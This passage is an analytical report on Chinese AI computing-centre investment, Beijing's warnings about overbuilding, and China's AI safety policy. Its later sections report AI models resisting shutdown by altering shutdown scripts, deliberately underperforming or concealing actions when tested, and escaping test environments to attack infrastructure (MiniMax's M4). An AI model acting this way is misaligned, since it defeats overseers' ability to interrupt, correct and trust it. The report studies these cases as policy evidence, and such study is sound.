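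Actual contract prices can be lower. In a 2025 contract of the Shenzhen Institutes of Advanced Technology, a state research organisation, a server with eight A800 chips cost 23,854 yuan for 29 days, or about 4.3 yuan per card-hour. At that price the western centre would need to sell 80 per cent of its hours. The newer and much more powerful H200 cost about 12.6 yuan per card-hour in the same contract, so the choice of chip matters a great deal.

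Operators' own estimates of the break-even point vary just as widely. Ferrario reports a minimum of 40 per cent use, while Keji Sishao puts the line at 70 per cent for small operators in the west. Guo Jin's figures for centres of this size fall on either side of the example's 49 per cent: most state-owned and western ones run at 25 to 45 per cent and lose money year after year, while the leading ones run at 60 to 85 per cent and make good profits.

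None of this includes the cost of buying the chips. ChinaTalk's *"Eastern Data, Western Compute" Is Fake* criticises the NDRC for justifying western data centres by electricity's share of operating costs, when construction and chips make up most of the total cost. ChinaTalk analyst Aqib Zakaria estimates that electricity is only about 5 per cent of the three-year cost of a 400-megawatt facility. In the example, even a fully booked centre charging 7 yuan would have only about 31 million yuan a year left after running costs. Over five years, that would repay about 157 million yuan of chips and construction. If the chips became obsolete after three years, it would repay only 94 million, 40 per cent less than the owner was counting on to repay its loans.

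### Remedies that would put more chips to work

The economists and newspapers writing about idle computing centres want customers to use the chips, whereas people who think a technology is dangerous usually want less of it, or want it in fewer hands. Sheng and colleagues want local governments to move from building fast to using well, and say outright that the aim is not to halt the industry. They would judge officials on actual use, commercial income and local jobs. They propose a warning system that would stop approvals where use is low, but they would also reward places that cut their losses early.

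The Economic Daily (2026), in *How to End Computing Shortage and Idleness at Once*, proposes that a new centre should need a list of specific uses and agreements with buyers to get approval. It would subsidise users instead of builders, so that centres survive only if there is demand for them. It also suggests that local state companies hand their centres to professional operators. At one centre it describes, the staff did not know the chips' software well, and use stayed low until the manufacturer's engineers came to work on site, then rose above 80 per cent.

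Wang Jiandong was already proposing in 2022 that eastern and western cities share the GDP and tax revenue from computing projects. An eastern city could then send its computing work west and still get a share of both, which would give it less reason to build its own centre.

If these proposals worked, China would build fewer computing centres, but its companies would probably train and run more AI. Connecting idle chips to customers, tuning their software and lowering the price of using them all make AI easier to develop. Leaving the idle centres as they are would do more to slow the technology.

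The proposals come from economists, commentators and newspapers, so they are weaker evidence of Beijing's intentions than its own rules would be. But the Economic Daily is a central state newspaper and would be unlikely to campaign for greater use of computing centres if the leadership opposed it.

### Solar panels, electric cars and motorways

Xi's question in July 2025 grouped AI with electric cars. Sheng and colleagues similarly compare AI to solar power and semiconductors, where companies and local governments rushed in together and whole industries lost money. They think the direction was right in both cases but the speed and scale were wrong.

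Semiconductors are the more telling of the two examples because few industries matter more to Beijing. It has spent heavily to reduce China's dependence on foreign chips, yet economists also complain about waste in the chip industry. Criticism of how local governments invest in an industry therefore does not mean that Beijing doubts the industry itself.

Ferrario finds the same pattern in transport, drawing on Li Xunlei, chief economist at Zhongtai Financial International. Passenger traffic in China peaked in 2012, but the country kept expanding its network. Guizhou, one of the poorest provinces, has almost as many kilometres of motorway as Japan, whose economy is thirteen times larger. In 2021, the last year for which the transport ministry published accounts, motorway tolls covered only about half of spending, most of which went on loan repayments and interest.

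Ferrario sees the common cause as a banking system that lends according to political priorities and gives too little weight to returns. The Strategist's *Abundant electricity isn't enough* puts more emphasis on rivalry between local governments, blaming it and speculation for idle data centres. These explanations complement each other, since a bank that lends to whatever Beijing favours will lend to every city that asks for a computing centre. Ferrario cites a report in the state magazine Banyuetan that one province in central China planned three centres with six times the capacity the area was expected to need.

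Ferrario's account also counts against the idea that economic discipline is holding AI back. If credit follows political priorities, Beijing encourages overbuilding each time it declares AI a priority, which works against its warnings about debt. Even if the leadership sincerely wants discipline, it may get little of it. Investment in information transmission, which includes data centres, grew by more than a quarter in the first half of 2026, while total investment fell.

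Xinzhi Guanchasuo is more relaxed about the result. Solar power, electric cars and batteries all went through reckless building and then a shake-out that efficient companies survived, and the account expects much the same of computing. If Beijing agrees, its warnings are an attempt to make the shake-out cheaper. But the account also points out that computing is harder to sort out than solar power, because a useful computing centre needs chips, networks, electricity and software that work together.

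### Could debt be a cover for something else?

Governments sometimes give a more acceptable reason for a policy than their real one. Chinese leaders might fear losing control of AI but prefer to talk about debt, perhaps to avoid alarming investors or admitting doubts about a technology they have promoted.

Chinese leaders could be using economic warnings as a cover for slowing AI on safety grounds, but they have little need for one. Xi has discussed AI safety in public, so the subject is not taboo. The economic problem is also real, as company accounts show, and specialists were describing it in 2022. Most importantly, the policy would do little to achieve the hidden aim. Stopping a county from buying 1,000 mid-range chips does almost nothing to slow Alibaba or DeepSeek, which need large clusters of matching, advanced chips. It might even help them if the electricity and credit go to better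 projects.

Economic concerns are enough to explain the warnings, but the evidence for them cannot rule out other motives, because a leader can have two reasons for the same policy. Someone in the leadership who was nervous about AI, for example, might welcome a campaign against wasteful computing centres without having started it.

Xi's warnings about overinvestment do not mention loss of control, which supporters of the economic reading can also cite in its favor. But he may still care about the subject, because he gave the warnings in speeches and on visits about cities, investment and industry, where it would have been out of place.

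This objection is correct, and the economic reading should not rely on the silence. If a leader who feared AI would still leave the subject out of nine economic speeches in ten, its absence from a few is very weak evidence. The targets of the warnings and the proposed remedies are better evidence, because they would probably be different if fear were the main motive. Beijing would care less about whether a centre had customers and more about what those customers were training. Xi would hardly have told Ulanqab in October 2026 to finish its computing centres on schedule.

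### If demand and returns rise

The economic reading can be tested because it implies that restraint depends on returns. If it is right, Beijing should become more willing to let local governments build data centres as demand grows and the centres become profitable. Demand for computing grows largely because AI systems are becoming more capable and more widely used, so a government that feared losing control of them would want tighter limits at that point.

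If prices rose to 10 yuan per card-hour, the western centre could cover its running costs by selling 34 per cent of its hours, compared with 49 per cent at 7 yuan. A project that looked reckless in 2025 might then look only optimistic, and the case for blocking the next one would be weaker.

Some places have already reached this point. In June 2026 Hu Rong, who had warned against treating chips like houses, told China Central Television that only about 2 per cent of the computing power on Wuhu's platform was still free (Wang Shiyu, Yang Ziqing and colleagues, 2026). A project manager there said customers wanted far more than the existing facilities could supply. Wuhu is close enough to companies in the Yangtze delta to serve them with very short delays. If Beijing's concern is returns, it should let Wuhu expand, even though a local state company is in charge and even if the new chips go to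 developers of powerful models.

Comparing data centres is a better test of this view than tracking national demand, which can soar while the wrong chips in the wrong places sit idle. If the view is right, Beijing should be lenient with centres that have paying customers and strict with those that do not, whatever kind of AI they serve. It should also become stricter if rents collapse, even if AI models stop improving.

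Guo Jin notes that a computing centre usually takes two to three years to build, so projects approved during a shortage may open during a glut. A careful planner might therefore keep some limits through a boom, and a short delay in relaxing them would be only weak evidence against the economic reading. The evidence would be stronger if Beijing refused to let a profitable, fully booked centre expand when its owner had little debt and the region had spare electricity.

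## The view that Beijing is redirecting AI spending

On this view, Beijing's warnings affect where China spends money on AI but hardly limit how much it spends. The government can object to half-empty computing centres and still want to spend more on AI. It can stop a county from building a centre that nobody will use and put the money into one with customers.

People who hold this view accept the economic reading's explanation that Beijing issued the warnings because of debt and duplication. They disagree with that reading about the warnings' effect, because a campaign against waste need not reduce total AI spending.

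This argument draws on several sources, none of which makes it in full. Trivium China, a consultancy that follows Chinese policy, describes the state's data-centre programme as a priority for Beijing and expects China to need far more investment. A contributor to *Forum: Technology in China's 15th Five-Year Plan*, published by Stanford University's DigiChina project, explains why Beijing would attack waste while trying to expand. The rest of the argument comes from the state's own plans.

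The DigiChina contributor argues that making advanced chips is now an engineering problem, and that the state can do little more to speed up the research but much more about how the country uses the chips it has. Better coordination would also help China whatever happens to American export controls.

The argument is strongest for scarce chips. If Chinese buyers can get only 100,000 advanced chips in a year and a county leaves 1,000 of them idle, better-run centres have 1,000 fewer. Stopping the county from buying them would put more chips to use without reducing the number China buys. The argument is weaker for the mid-range and low-end chips that local state companies tend to buy. If a county cancels an order for those, there may be no other buyer, and spending would then fall, though China would lose little useful computing power.

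### What AI Plus asks for

The State Council published its AI Plus opinions on 26 August 2025, about six weeks after Xi asked whether every province should develop AI. "Opinions" are policy documents that set a direction for ministries and local governments, which then work out the details.

In *Deepening the Implementation of the "Artificial Intelligence+" Initiative* (2025), the State Council calls for the use of AI in six fields: science, industry, consumption, people's livelihoods, government and international cooperation. It wants the adoption rate of new smart devices and AI agents (programs that carry out tasks for their users) to pass 70 per cent by 2027 and 90 per cent by 2030. It lists uses such as crop breeding, teaching, medical diagnosis and elderly care.

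Even if adoption is defined loosely, these uses would need a great deal of computing power. If the State Council tried to hold down total AI spending, it would make its own targets harder to meet.

Point 9 of the opinions, on computing power, sets no target for the amount and mostly concerns how to arrange and share what China builds. The State Council wants to improve the national layout of computing centres, make fuller use of the East Data, West Computing hubs, and match supply more closely with demand. It also supports work on AI chips and very large clusters, and asks for cloud services that ordinary customers can afford.

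The State Council calls for more support from public budgets and the financial system, and in the same point asks for better evaluation and risk management of state investment in AI. At a briefing three days later, NDRC officials also promised funding and warned against following the crowd, as Zhu reported in *China's Top Planning Agency Issues Roadmap*.

### How the national computing network would work

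The national computing network is Beijing's plan to connect data centres and manage their capacity as one system. A company that needs AI chips usually has to find a centre with room, agree on a price and adapt its software to the equipment. It may not know that another centre a thousand kilometres away has suitable chips sitting idle.

East Data, West Computing designates eight hub regions where Beijing wants to concentrate large data centres. Ulanqab, in Inner Mongolia, belongs to the hub around Beijing, Tianjin and Hebei.

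Operators then have to link the centres. Data takes less than five milliseconds to travel between Ulanqab and Beijing, according to Xinhua's *Inside China's "unlikely" AI computing hub* (2026), which is fast enough to run a chatbot there. Setting common standards is harder, because the centres have different owners and use different chips. The industry ministry's *Action Plan for Computing Interconnection* (2025) calls for shared standards, identifiers and platforms by 2026, and for standard connections between most of the country's public computing resources by 2028.

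Under central scheduling, a firm in Shanghai might ask a platform for 500 chips for a weekend, and the platform would look for a centre with enough free capacity, the right kind of chip and an acceptable price. If this worked well, some idle centres would get customers, and eastern cities would have less reason to build their own. Charlie Dai, an analyst at the research firm Forrester, told Bloomberg that a unified network would pool fragmented regional resources and give companies broader access to powerful computing.

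Scheduling cannot make every data centre useful. Chips that train a large model together exchange data constantly, so a developer cannot borrow 100 idle chips in each of ten cities and treat them as one cluster of 1,000. Running a finished model is easier to spread across cities, because one user's question rarely depends on another's.

Beijing also wants most of those chips to be Chinese. Officials have discussed using domestic suppliers such as Huawei for at least 80 per cent of the technology in a national data-centre plan, according to Bloomberg's *China Preps $295 Billion Plan to Fund Nationwide AI Buildout* (2026). Liu Yuanyuan (2026) reports in *Computing Network to See 4 Trillion Yuan in New Direct Investment* that the national supercomputing network's main site in Zhengzhou already runs 60,000 Chinese AI chips.

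A shortage of domestic chips could limit the expansion more than any warning does. If Huawei and other Chinese chipmakers cannot make enough, a province will miss its targets however much money it has. It would then be more important for Beijing to decide which data centres get the chips.

### The orders to build

In 2026 the central government made the computing network one of "six networks" of infrastructure, alongside those for water, electricity, next-generation communications, underground pipes and logistics. Officials present the six networks partly as a way to raise domestic demand and stabilise investment, which gives Beijing a reason largely unrelated to AI to keep building.

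Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang toured computing centres in Beijing, Hebei and Inner Mongolia in mid-May 2026. Ding, a member of the Politburo Standing Committee, China's top leadership body, asked for "orderly development" and better use of scattered resources. He also wanted officials to build the national computing network faster, and developers to improve domestic hardware and software from "usable" to "highly effective", according to Xinhua's *Chinese vice-premier calls for accelerating national integrated computing network* (2026).

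State television reported in its coverage of the trip that Inner Mongolia planned to invest 731.1 billion yuan in computing. Projects already operating made up only 7.46 per cent of this, or about 55 billion yuan, according to Trivium China's *Ding Xuexiang tours data centers to push compute buildout* (2026). Trivium asks whether such large provincial expansions conflict with the orders against overbuilding.

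As with Xi's advice in Ulanqab, there is no conflict if the warnings are about where to build. But a hub can be overbuilt too. Official encouragement did not fill the western data centres that were more than half empty in 2022.

People's Daily (2026) reports that Ulanqab's computing industry used 93.4 per cent more electricity in the first five months of 2026 than a year earlier. This suggests that operators were running the new equipment, but their revenue grew more slowly than their investment. Revenue rose by 21.4 per cent to 2.92 billion yuan, while investment rose by 37.3 per cent to 6.02 billion.

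On 20 July, Premier Li Qiang chaired a State Council meeting on the progress of the six networks. The meeting called for faster construction suited to each place and industry, and for secure funding. It also told officials to balance building with use and to pay more attention to management and operation. The official account in People's Daily contains no suggestion that the computing network should be smaller.

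The Party's Central Committee and the State Council gave similar instructions on 9 October, a week before Xi's visit to Ulanqab. Their *Opinions on Developing New Quality Productive Forces* (2026) tell officials to build the national computing network and strengthen the supply of computing power. The *Opinions* also ask regions to develop different, complementary industries and avoid involution-style competition.

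Under these opinions, officials who cause major losses by rushing into an industry or investing blindly will face serious consequences. Ren Zhongbao of the NDRC quoted the clause at a briefing on 20 October, according to China National Radio's *NDRC: Resolutely Avoid a "Headlong Rush"* (2026). Ren said the NDRC would also make provincial planners check city and county plans against national ones, which could stop a duplicate project before it gets funding.

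Ren gave hydrogen as his example of an overheated industry. He said the NDRC was preparing a plan to decide where major hydrogen projects should go and assign different roles to local governments. In July, by contrast, the commission had promised to help computing investors secure land, power and other inputs. It may still worry about computing centres, but its public position on them was much more encouraging than its position on hydrogen.

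CCTV Finance's *Major Document on New Quality Productive Forces* (2026) quotes two NDRC researchers on the October opinions. Liu Zhenzhong said local governments must not use them as an excuse to copy fashionable projects or burn money. Lin Xiaofeng called for coordinating the construction of computing facilities and spreading AI through every industry. Someone who thinks Beijing is redirecting AI spending would see these as two parts of the same policy.

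### What the large sums measure

Reports about this programme give several very large sums. These sums measure different things, and some of the money is counted in more than one.

| Amount | What it covers | Status |
|---|---|---|
| About 4 trillion yuan, 2026–2030 | New direct investment in the computing network | Estimate |
| About 2 trillion yuan over five years | Data centres, most of them run by state firms | Draft plan |
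| 3.8 trillion yuan by 2030 | Information infrastructure of all kinds | Ministry plan |
| At least 300 billion yuan, 2026–2030 | Bank of China and its partners' finance for the computing industry | Pledge |
| More than 660 billion yuan | Bank of China's finance for the wider AI industry | Already provided |
| More than 1 trillion yuan by September 2025 | East Data, West Computing | Already invested |

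Spokesperson Jiang Yi gave the 4 trillion yuan estimate at an NDRC press conference on 31 July 2026, attributing it to unnamed "relevant institutions", according to National Business Daily's *Institutions Estimate 4 Trillion Yuan of New Direct Investment in Computing Networks* (2026). Jiang added that companies would do most of the investing.

Later reports made the number sound more certain. Xinhua's *China's computing power networks to see 4 trln yuan* (2026) left out the unnamed institutions and said the networks "are expected to receive" the money. By late August, the state broadcaster CCTV reported in *4 Trillion Yuan! The Investment Opportunity Is Here* (2026) that the NDRC had "made clear" that the investment would come. But Jiang had not announced a budget or committed the government to any spending.

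Bloomberg reported the 2 trillion yuan plan, worth about $295 billion, on 9 June. Its unnamed sources said the discussions were at an early stage and the details could change. Most of the money would come from central government debt and state investment funds, supplemented by bank loans and private capital. State firms such as China Mobile and China Telecom would run most of the centres. The NDRC and the finance ministry did not respond to Bloomberg's questions.

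In January 2025 the NDRC and two other agencies issued guidelines on data infrastructure, and officials projected the same amount of investment, about 2 trillion yuan over five years, according to Trivium China's *China's USD 295 billion AI buildout is old news* (2026). Trivium treats this as the same programme as the data centre plan Bloomberg described, though the guidelines covered data infrastructure in general.

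Bank of China, a big state-owned bank, announced its pledge on 12 September 2026 at a national computing conference. Its partners include the three state telecom carriers, an insurer, an asset manager and a leasing company. Together they plan to support at least 100 major intelligent computing centres, according to Yicai's *Bank of China Launches Computing Finance Initiative* (2026).

The pledge is smaller than the amount the bank says it has already provided to AI companies. In October its chairman, Ge Haijiao, said it had put more than 660 billion yuan into the AI industry through work with over 5,200 companies, JRJ reported in *Bank of China Chairman Ge Haijiao* (2026). That money could have gone to chip makers or software firms as well as computing centres. An earlier bank page, *Empowering Innovation through Technology Finance*, puts its outstanding credit to the industry at more than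 400 billion yuan. The difference between the two figures does not show how much the bank has lent since, because outstanding credit excludes repaid loans and Ge's total may include them.

Adding the sums would count the same centres several times. If a state telecom company builds a centre for 1 billion yuan and borrows 700 million of it from Bank of China, the investment is still 1 billion. The centre could appear in the NDRC's estimate, in the draft plan that Bloomberg described and, through the loan, in the bank's pledge.

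No official has explained the 4 trillion as 2 trillion from the state and 2 trillion from private companies. That split is possible, since Bloomberg's figure leaves out firms such as Alibaba and Tencent. But Jiang's remark about company investment does not separate public money from private, because state telecom companies also count as companies.

The ministry plan projects 3.8 trillion yuan of investment in information infrastructure of all kinds, according to *China to invest 3.8 trillion yuan in information infrastructure by 2030* (2026). That is less than the NDRC's estimate for computing alone, so the two bodies must be counting different companies or different kinds of investment. The plan also sets a target of 9,800 EFLOPS of AI computing power, a measure of how many calculations the chips can do each second. Trivium's figures for Inner Mongolia imply a national total of about 1,600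 EFLOPS in spring 2026, so the target would require roughly a sixfold increase.

Only two of the sums in the table describe money that has already moved. They are the bank's 660 billion yuan and the more than 1 trillion yuan that East Data, West Computing had attracted by September 2025. The second figure comes from the National Data Administration, which is in charge of data policy, and is reported in CCTV+'s *China-Computing Project/Social Investment* (2025). Much of that 1 trillion must have gone in before Xi's warnings, so it is weak evidence of their effect.

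The plans are modest by American standards. Even 4 trillion yuan comes to about $118 billion a year, while Bloomberg put the AI spending plans of leading American companies at $725 billion for 2026. Data centres cost less to build in China, but the difference is too small to close that gap. Trivium China calls the 2 trillion yuan figure "peanuts", but the warnings cannot explain why that figure is so low, because officials gave the same number six months before Xi spoke.

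Some banks are trying to direct credit towards computing that customers use. State-owned lenders have begun offering "token loans", which depend on how much computing power a company uses or how many tokens it processes. Tokens are the small pieces of text that language models read and write. Each loan is typically worth several million yuan, according to Caixin's *Chinese Banks Launch 'Token Loans' to Fund AI Firms* (2026).

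In *Guangdong Launches 'Token Loan' to Finance China's Booming Computing-Power Sector*, the economist Dong Ximiao told Yicai that token use gives banks a direct view of a company's business activity. Token use is a better sign of demand than full server racks, although a company can process many tokens at a loss. The token loans are far too small to fund a computing centre, but they help the customers, whose demand may then keep a centre open.

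### Would China have spent more without the warnings?

Beijing's plans show that it wants more computing power, but the warnings could still have limited total AI spending. Spending can rise and still be lower than it would have been without them.

Suppose China invested 60 billion yuan in computing centres one year and would have invested 100 billion the next if there had been no warnings. Because of the warnings, local governments drop projects worth 30 billion. If investors put all of that money into the hubs, the total is still 100 billion and the warnings have only changed where it is spent. If they put in 10 billion and keep the rest, the total is 80 billion, which is a third more than the year before but 20 billion less than it would have been.

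To tell these cases apart, a researcher would need to know what happened to the money and chips from abandoned projects. The warning redirected spending if the bank lent to another computing centre and the manufacturer found another buyer, but reduced it if the bank bought government bonds and the chips stayed in a warehouse.

Comparing the hubs with the rest of the country would not be enough. In the example where all the money moves, the hubs gain 30 billion yuan and other places lose 30 billion, so the gap between them grows by 60 billion. A researcher who assumed the warnings had no effect on the hubs would report a cut of 60 billion, even though total spending had not changed.

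Officials projected 2 trillion yuan in January 2025, before the July warnings. Bloomberg's sources gave the same amount in June 2026, and the NDRC cited 4 trillion a month later. These figures show no sign that Beijing lowered its plans after the warnings. But the projections cover different things, and the plans might have grown even more without the warnings, because demand was rising fast. Caixin reports that China's daily token use rose from 100 billion to more than 140 trillion in two years.

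Construction figures also show growth. By the end of June 2026, China had 2.8 times as much AI computing capacity as a year earlier, according to JRJ's *NDRC: Computing Network to See 4 Trillion Yuan in New Direct Investment* (2026). CCTV counted more than 150 computing and data-centre projects worth at least 100 million yuan each in the first seven months of 2026. In August, Inner Mongolia signed contracts for 13 projects worth 136.1 billion yuan. The three state telecom carriers were also spending more on computing. The warnings did not stop the expansion, but these figures cannot show whether they slowed it.

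The figures also do not clearly show money moving towards the hubs. Inner Mongolia's computing capacity nearly quadrupled in a little under two years, according to Xinhua. If the growth was steady, capacity slightly more than doubled each year, which is slower than the national increase in the year to June 2026. The periods differ and the regional figure may include ordinary computing as well as AI, so Inner Mongolia may not have fallen behind. Still, a rise in the favoured regions' share would support the view that Beijing has redirected a large amount of money, and these figures do not establish one.

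There is therefore much better evidence that Beijing intends to redirect AI spending than that it has succeeded. Its orders call for both more computing power and tighter control over where local governments build. There appears to be no public count of the projects that local governments dropped because of the warnings, or record of what happened to the money. Without that information, nobody can say whether the warnings reduced total spending, or by how much.

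The threat of punishment in the October 2026 opinions could yet reduce spending that Beijing wants to keep. Officials who might lose their careers over a failed centre could turn down good projects along with bad ones. Any such effect will take time to appear because computing centres usually take two to three years to build. Much of the capacity that opened by mid-2026 came from projects begun before Xi's first warning, and most of the centres that local governments approved after it will open in 2027 or 2028.

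## The view that fear of losing control also restrains Beijing

Some observers think Chinese leaders now take seriously the danger that a highly capable AI model might escape human control. This would give them a reason to slow AI that is unrelated to debt or to the money lost on computing centres without customers, since even a very profitable model might escape control.

The case for this view draws on the work of several groups. Concordia AI, a Beijing AI safety organisation, tracks how Chinese regulators and developers handle the most capable models. The Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, has analysed China's main safety document. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit that considers superhuman AI a threat to human survival, has collected warnings by Chinese officials and scientists. This work is good evidence that the concern exists, but the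 further inference that it limits spending or training is harder to support.

The best argument for this view is that official concern has grown as the models have improved. In April 2025 Xi spoke in general terms about keeping AI controllable. By July 2026 he was calling for measures against "loss of control", and two months later a committee under the internet regulator described models that refuse to shut down. Xiaomeng Lu of the consultancy Eurasia Group told DigiChina that Chinese decision-makers gave the safety of large models a low priority while those models lagged, and became more proactive as the models approached the frontier. Demand for computing was also rising in those months, so poor returns do not explain the change.

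Recent tests also suggest that checking a model just before its release may be too late. Ma (2026) reports in *Chinese AI firms strengthen security measures, including delaying release of parameters*, an article in the state newspaper Global Times, that the Chinese developer MiniMax found during testing and further training that its new M4 model could chain software flaws together to escape its test environment and attack the company's own infrastructure. MiniMax then strengthened its defences. Such a finding would give a regulator reason to want a say before training finished, however profitable the model was likely to be.

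### From "controllable" to "loss of control"

On 25 April 2025 Xi chaired a Politburo study session on AI, the first since 2018. He said AI had brought "unprecedented risks and challenges" and called for systems to monitor the technology, give early warning of risks and respond to emergencies, according to Xinhua's *At the 20th Collective Study Session of the CCP Central Committee Politburo* (2025). He wanted AI to be safe, reliable and controllable.

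"Controllable" has several meanings in Chinese policy. In the same speech, Xi called for an "autonomously controllable" system of AI hardware and software, meaning one that does not depend on foreign suppliers. Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies, a German think tank, told DigiChina that "control" can also refer to politics or cybersecurity. Xi also called for coordinated construction of computing infrastructure at the session, which suggests he was not trying to slow AI down.

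The Politburo may still have heard about the risk of losing control of AI that day. Zheng Nanning, the professor who lectured at the session, warned three months later that people could lose control of AI that repeatedly improves itself, according to Concordia AI's *Special Edition: World AI Conference Recap*. Xinhua did not report what Zheng told the Politburo.

Xi warned about loss of control at another Politburo study session in January 2026, on future technologies in general. Arcesati says Xi's first known use of the phrase about AI was in his keynote at the World AI Conference in Shanghai on 17 July 2026. In that speech, *Joining Hands to Build a Just and Equitable System for Global AI Governance* (2026), he said AI must stay "always under human control" and that governments should "constantly refine measures to forestall loss of control".

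These are clear words from the country's most powerful official. But his first recommendation in the same speech was to encourage open source, along with faster innovation and wider use of AI. A company that publishes its model gives up most of its ability to correct it later, so someone mainly afraid of losing control would probably not have recommended open source first. Arcesati doubts the speech shows that Chinese leaders share the international AI safety community's fear that a system may pursue goals its makers did not intend.

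In its summary, *President Xi Jinping Attends the Opening Ceremony*, China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs (2026) kept the line about human control but left out the sentence about loss of control. The ministry cut most of the speech's closing passage, where that sentence appeared, so the omission probably means little.

MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) quotes Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang telling the World Economic Forum in January 2025 that reckless competition among countries would lead to a "gray rhino", an obvious danger that people ignore. Yet by May 2026 Ding was asking officials to build the national computing network faster. He may well have meant both, but the danger he described did not lead him to ask for less computing power.

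These speeches set priorities for ministries, but developers have no new obligations until an agency writes a rule. Kendra Schaefer of Trivium China expected the July speech to bring more testing before release and stricter limits on what companies may publish.

The five-year plan for 2026–2030 also works through ministries and local governments, which have to carry it out. The plan itself does not require developers to pay or wait. *Xi offers AI olive branch to the world* (Ng and Chan, 2026) reports that it prioritises progress in frontier science and technology, including AI. Its call for "orderly" construction of computing facilities is about coordinating where they are built.

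### What the national safety framework asks for

TC260, China's national cybersecurity standards committee, gives the most detailed official account of loss of control in its *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026). Xinhua's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0 Released* (2026) reports that TC260 published the framework on 14 September 2026 with help from research institutes and companies, under the guidance of the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), which regulates the internet, data and AI.

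TC260 says in its preface that AI already shows signs of accelerating its own development, through models that learn and improve themselves. It calls for attention and vigilance over whether the technology's speed and direction will exceed what people can foresee and control. One of its five principles is to prevent loss of control.

The committee also gives examples from industry reports. Some models told to shut down have altered or disabled the shutdown script and continued their task. Others detected that they were being tested and deliberately performed worse, or concealed what they had done. In some cases, models trying to raise their test scores broke out of isolation and intruded into real outside systems. TC260 says such behaviour makes it harder to interrupt a system and to trust safety tests. This concern about control is separate from the concern that counties will waste money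 on chips.

But in the same document TC260 calls innovation and development the "first priority". It asks regulators to be tolerant towards research and to use sandboxes, which are supervised trials where companies can make mistakes without the usual consequences.

In a transcript in Huaqiaowang's *AI Safety Governance, Upgraded Again!* (2026), a host on the state television programme News 1+1 described the framework as a guiding document, not a mandatory law. The legal scholar Wen Yuheng replied that regulators could still use it as a yardstick when they supervise companies. Developers that follow the guidance will have to pay for tests and safeguards. Ignoring the guidance breaks no law, though it may make a developer's later dealings with regulators harder.

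Guidance can become binding rules. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) called the 2025 version of the framework "not a binding regulatory document" but thought it could preview technical standards and possibly regulations. Since then, CAICT, the state research institute, has added deception and loss of control to its safety tests for AI models, a change made in February 2026, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26*. TC260 has also proposed standards for AI agents. Concordia AI's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* says the committee's report on agents mainly covers everyday risks such as data leaks, but that its measures for limiting autonomy suggest "some concern about loss of human control".

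State bodies give the problem different weight. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24* reports that around the end of 2025 a major state-affiliated think tank acknowledged that people might lose control of artificial general intelligence, but ranked this as a medium-to-low priority because it was unlikely soon. In September 2026, by contrast, the newsletter ran a headline saying that the country's AI regulator "flags loss-of-control" risks. Official opinion may have shifted in between, or the two bodies may disagree.

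The courts could make autonomous AI expensive for developers before regulators do. An opinion from the Supreme People's Court holds providers of AI software liable for harm only if they were at fault. The official commentary adds that the more autonomous a system is, the more care its developer and provider owe, according to Yablonskaya (2026), in *China AI Safety Regulation Monthly Monitor, Issue 2 (October 2026)*. A developer could therefore have to pay damages for something its agent did unasked. But it would pay only after the harm, which might be as ordinary as the deletion of a customer's files. The opinion gives companies a reason to add safeguards, but it doesn't give anyone the power to stop a training run.

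### What else officials mean by AI safety

The Chinese word *anquan* means both safety and security, and officials use it for several different aims. One is content control, which governs what chatbots say, especially about politics. Another is social stability, which covers concerns about job losses, rumours and emotional dependence on AI companions. Officials also use the word for data security, which means protecting personal information and state secrets, and for preventing people from misusing AI to do harm, such as by having it write malicious software.

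Loss of control differs from misuse because no person has to want the harm. A model that helps a criminal break into a bank is being misused, since it is doing what its user asked. Loss of control would include a model breaking into a company's servers, without being asked, to improve its own test score. Some measures, such as keeping a model off the open internet, help with both problems. Others, such as checking customers' identities, may stop a criminal but will not prevent loss of control.

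TC260 includes all of these in one framework. It lists models that resist shutdown alongside models that produce illegal information, leak personal data or discriminate. It also counts foreign export controls as a safety risk, because they can cut off supplies of chips and software. An official who says that a project raises "AI safety" concerns could therefore mean any of these risks, not only loss of control.

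"Loss of control" can also be ambiguous. The Carnegie Endowment noted that the 2025 framework discussed catastrophic risks in more depth than the first version. But one of the framework's warnings about "loss of control" concerned the spread of knowledge about nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, which is a danger of misuse. According to China Daily, Wang Yingchun of the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory said in a commentary on the CAC's website that the framework was meant to protect national security, social stability and humanity's long-term survival. The first two are more familiar concerns of the Party.

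Much of the recent discussion in China has been about misuse. At the July 2026 conference, Concordia AI's founder, Brian Tse, told Sixth Tone that he had seen more discussion of cybersecurity and protecting critical infrastructure. He said many experts there feared that "threats and potential misuse are developing faster than society's current defenses".

### How the registration of AI services works

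China already requires companies to register many AI services before offering them to the public. In August 2026 Compliance Week's *China's "Mythos moment" is coming. Its release gate is already built* (2026) called the country's controls a "release gate" for its most powerful models. (Mythos is a model from the American company Anthropic with strong hacking abilities.)

The basic rules are the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services, which the CAC and six other agencies, including the NDRC, issued in July 2023. They apply to services that generate text, images or other content for the public in mainland China. If a service could influence public opinion or mobilise people, the company must carry out a security assessment and register its algorithm. In practice, this requirement covers most public chatbots.

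A company first checks its training data and tests the model's answers. It then sends the results to the CAC's provincial office, which reviews them and may run its own tests before passing the application to the national office. After approval, the company can launch the service and must display the registration details. A company that builds an app on somebody else's registered model usually goes through a simpler local procedure.

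Under TC260's 2024 requirements for these assessments, a company must prepare at least 2,000 test questions covering 31 risks. Assessors ask at least 1,000 of them, and at least 90 per cent of the answers must be acceptable. Eight of the risks fall under "core socialist values" and include content that undermines state power or national unity. The rest cover discrimination, commercial wrongdoing, violations of people's rights (including privacy) and unreliable answers in specialised fields such as medicine.

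None of the 31 is about a model escaping human control. TC260 told companies to be cautious about systems that might deceive people, or copy or modify themselves, but it set no pass mark for this. Registration therefore mainly serves content control and social stability, with some attention to personal data.

Registration can be expensive for a developer, which has to pay for testing, filters and staff. A delay of a few months can be worse, since rivals may have released something better by then. But the 2023 rules exempt companies that develop AI without offering it to the public in mainland China. A developer can train a model of any size and use it internally without registering it, so registration comes too late to prevent a model from escaping during that period.

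A release gate can still discourage training, because a company that expects regulators to hold back a model for a year may decide that the model is not worth training. The CAC could also add tests for deception or resistance to shutdown to its existing procedure, which would make registration a real check on loss of control. At present, registration is better evidence that Beijing can restrain AI developers than that it does so out of fear of losing control.

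### Has Beijing stopped a training run?

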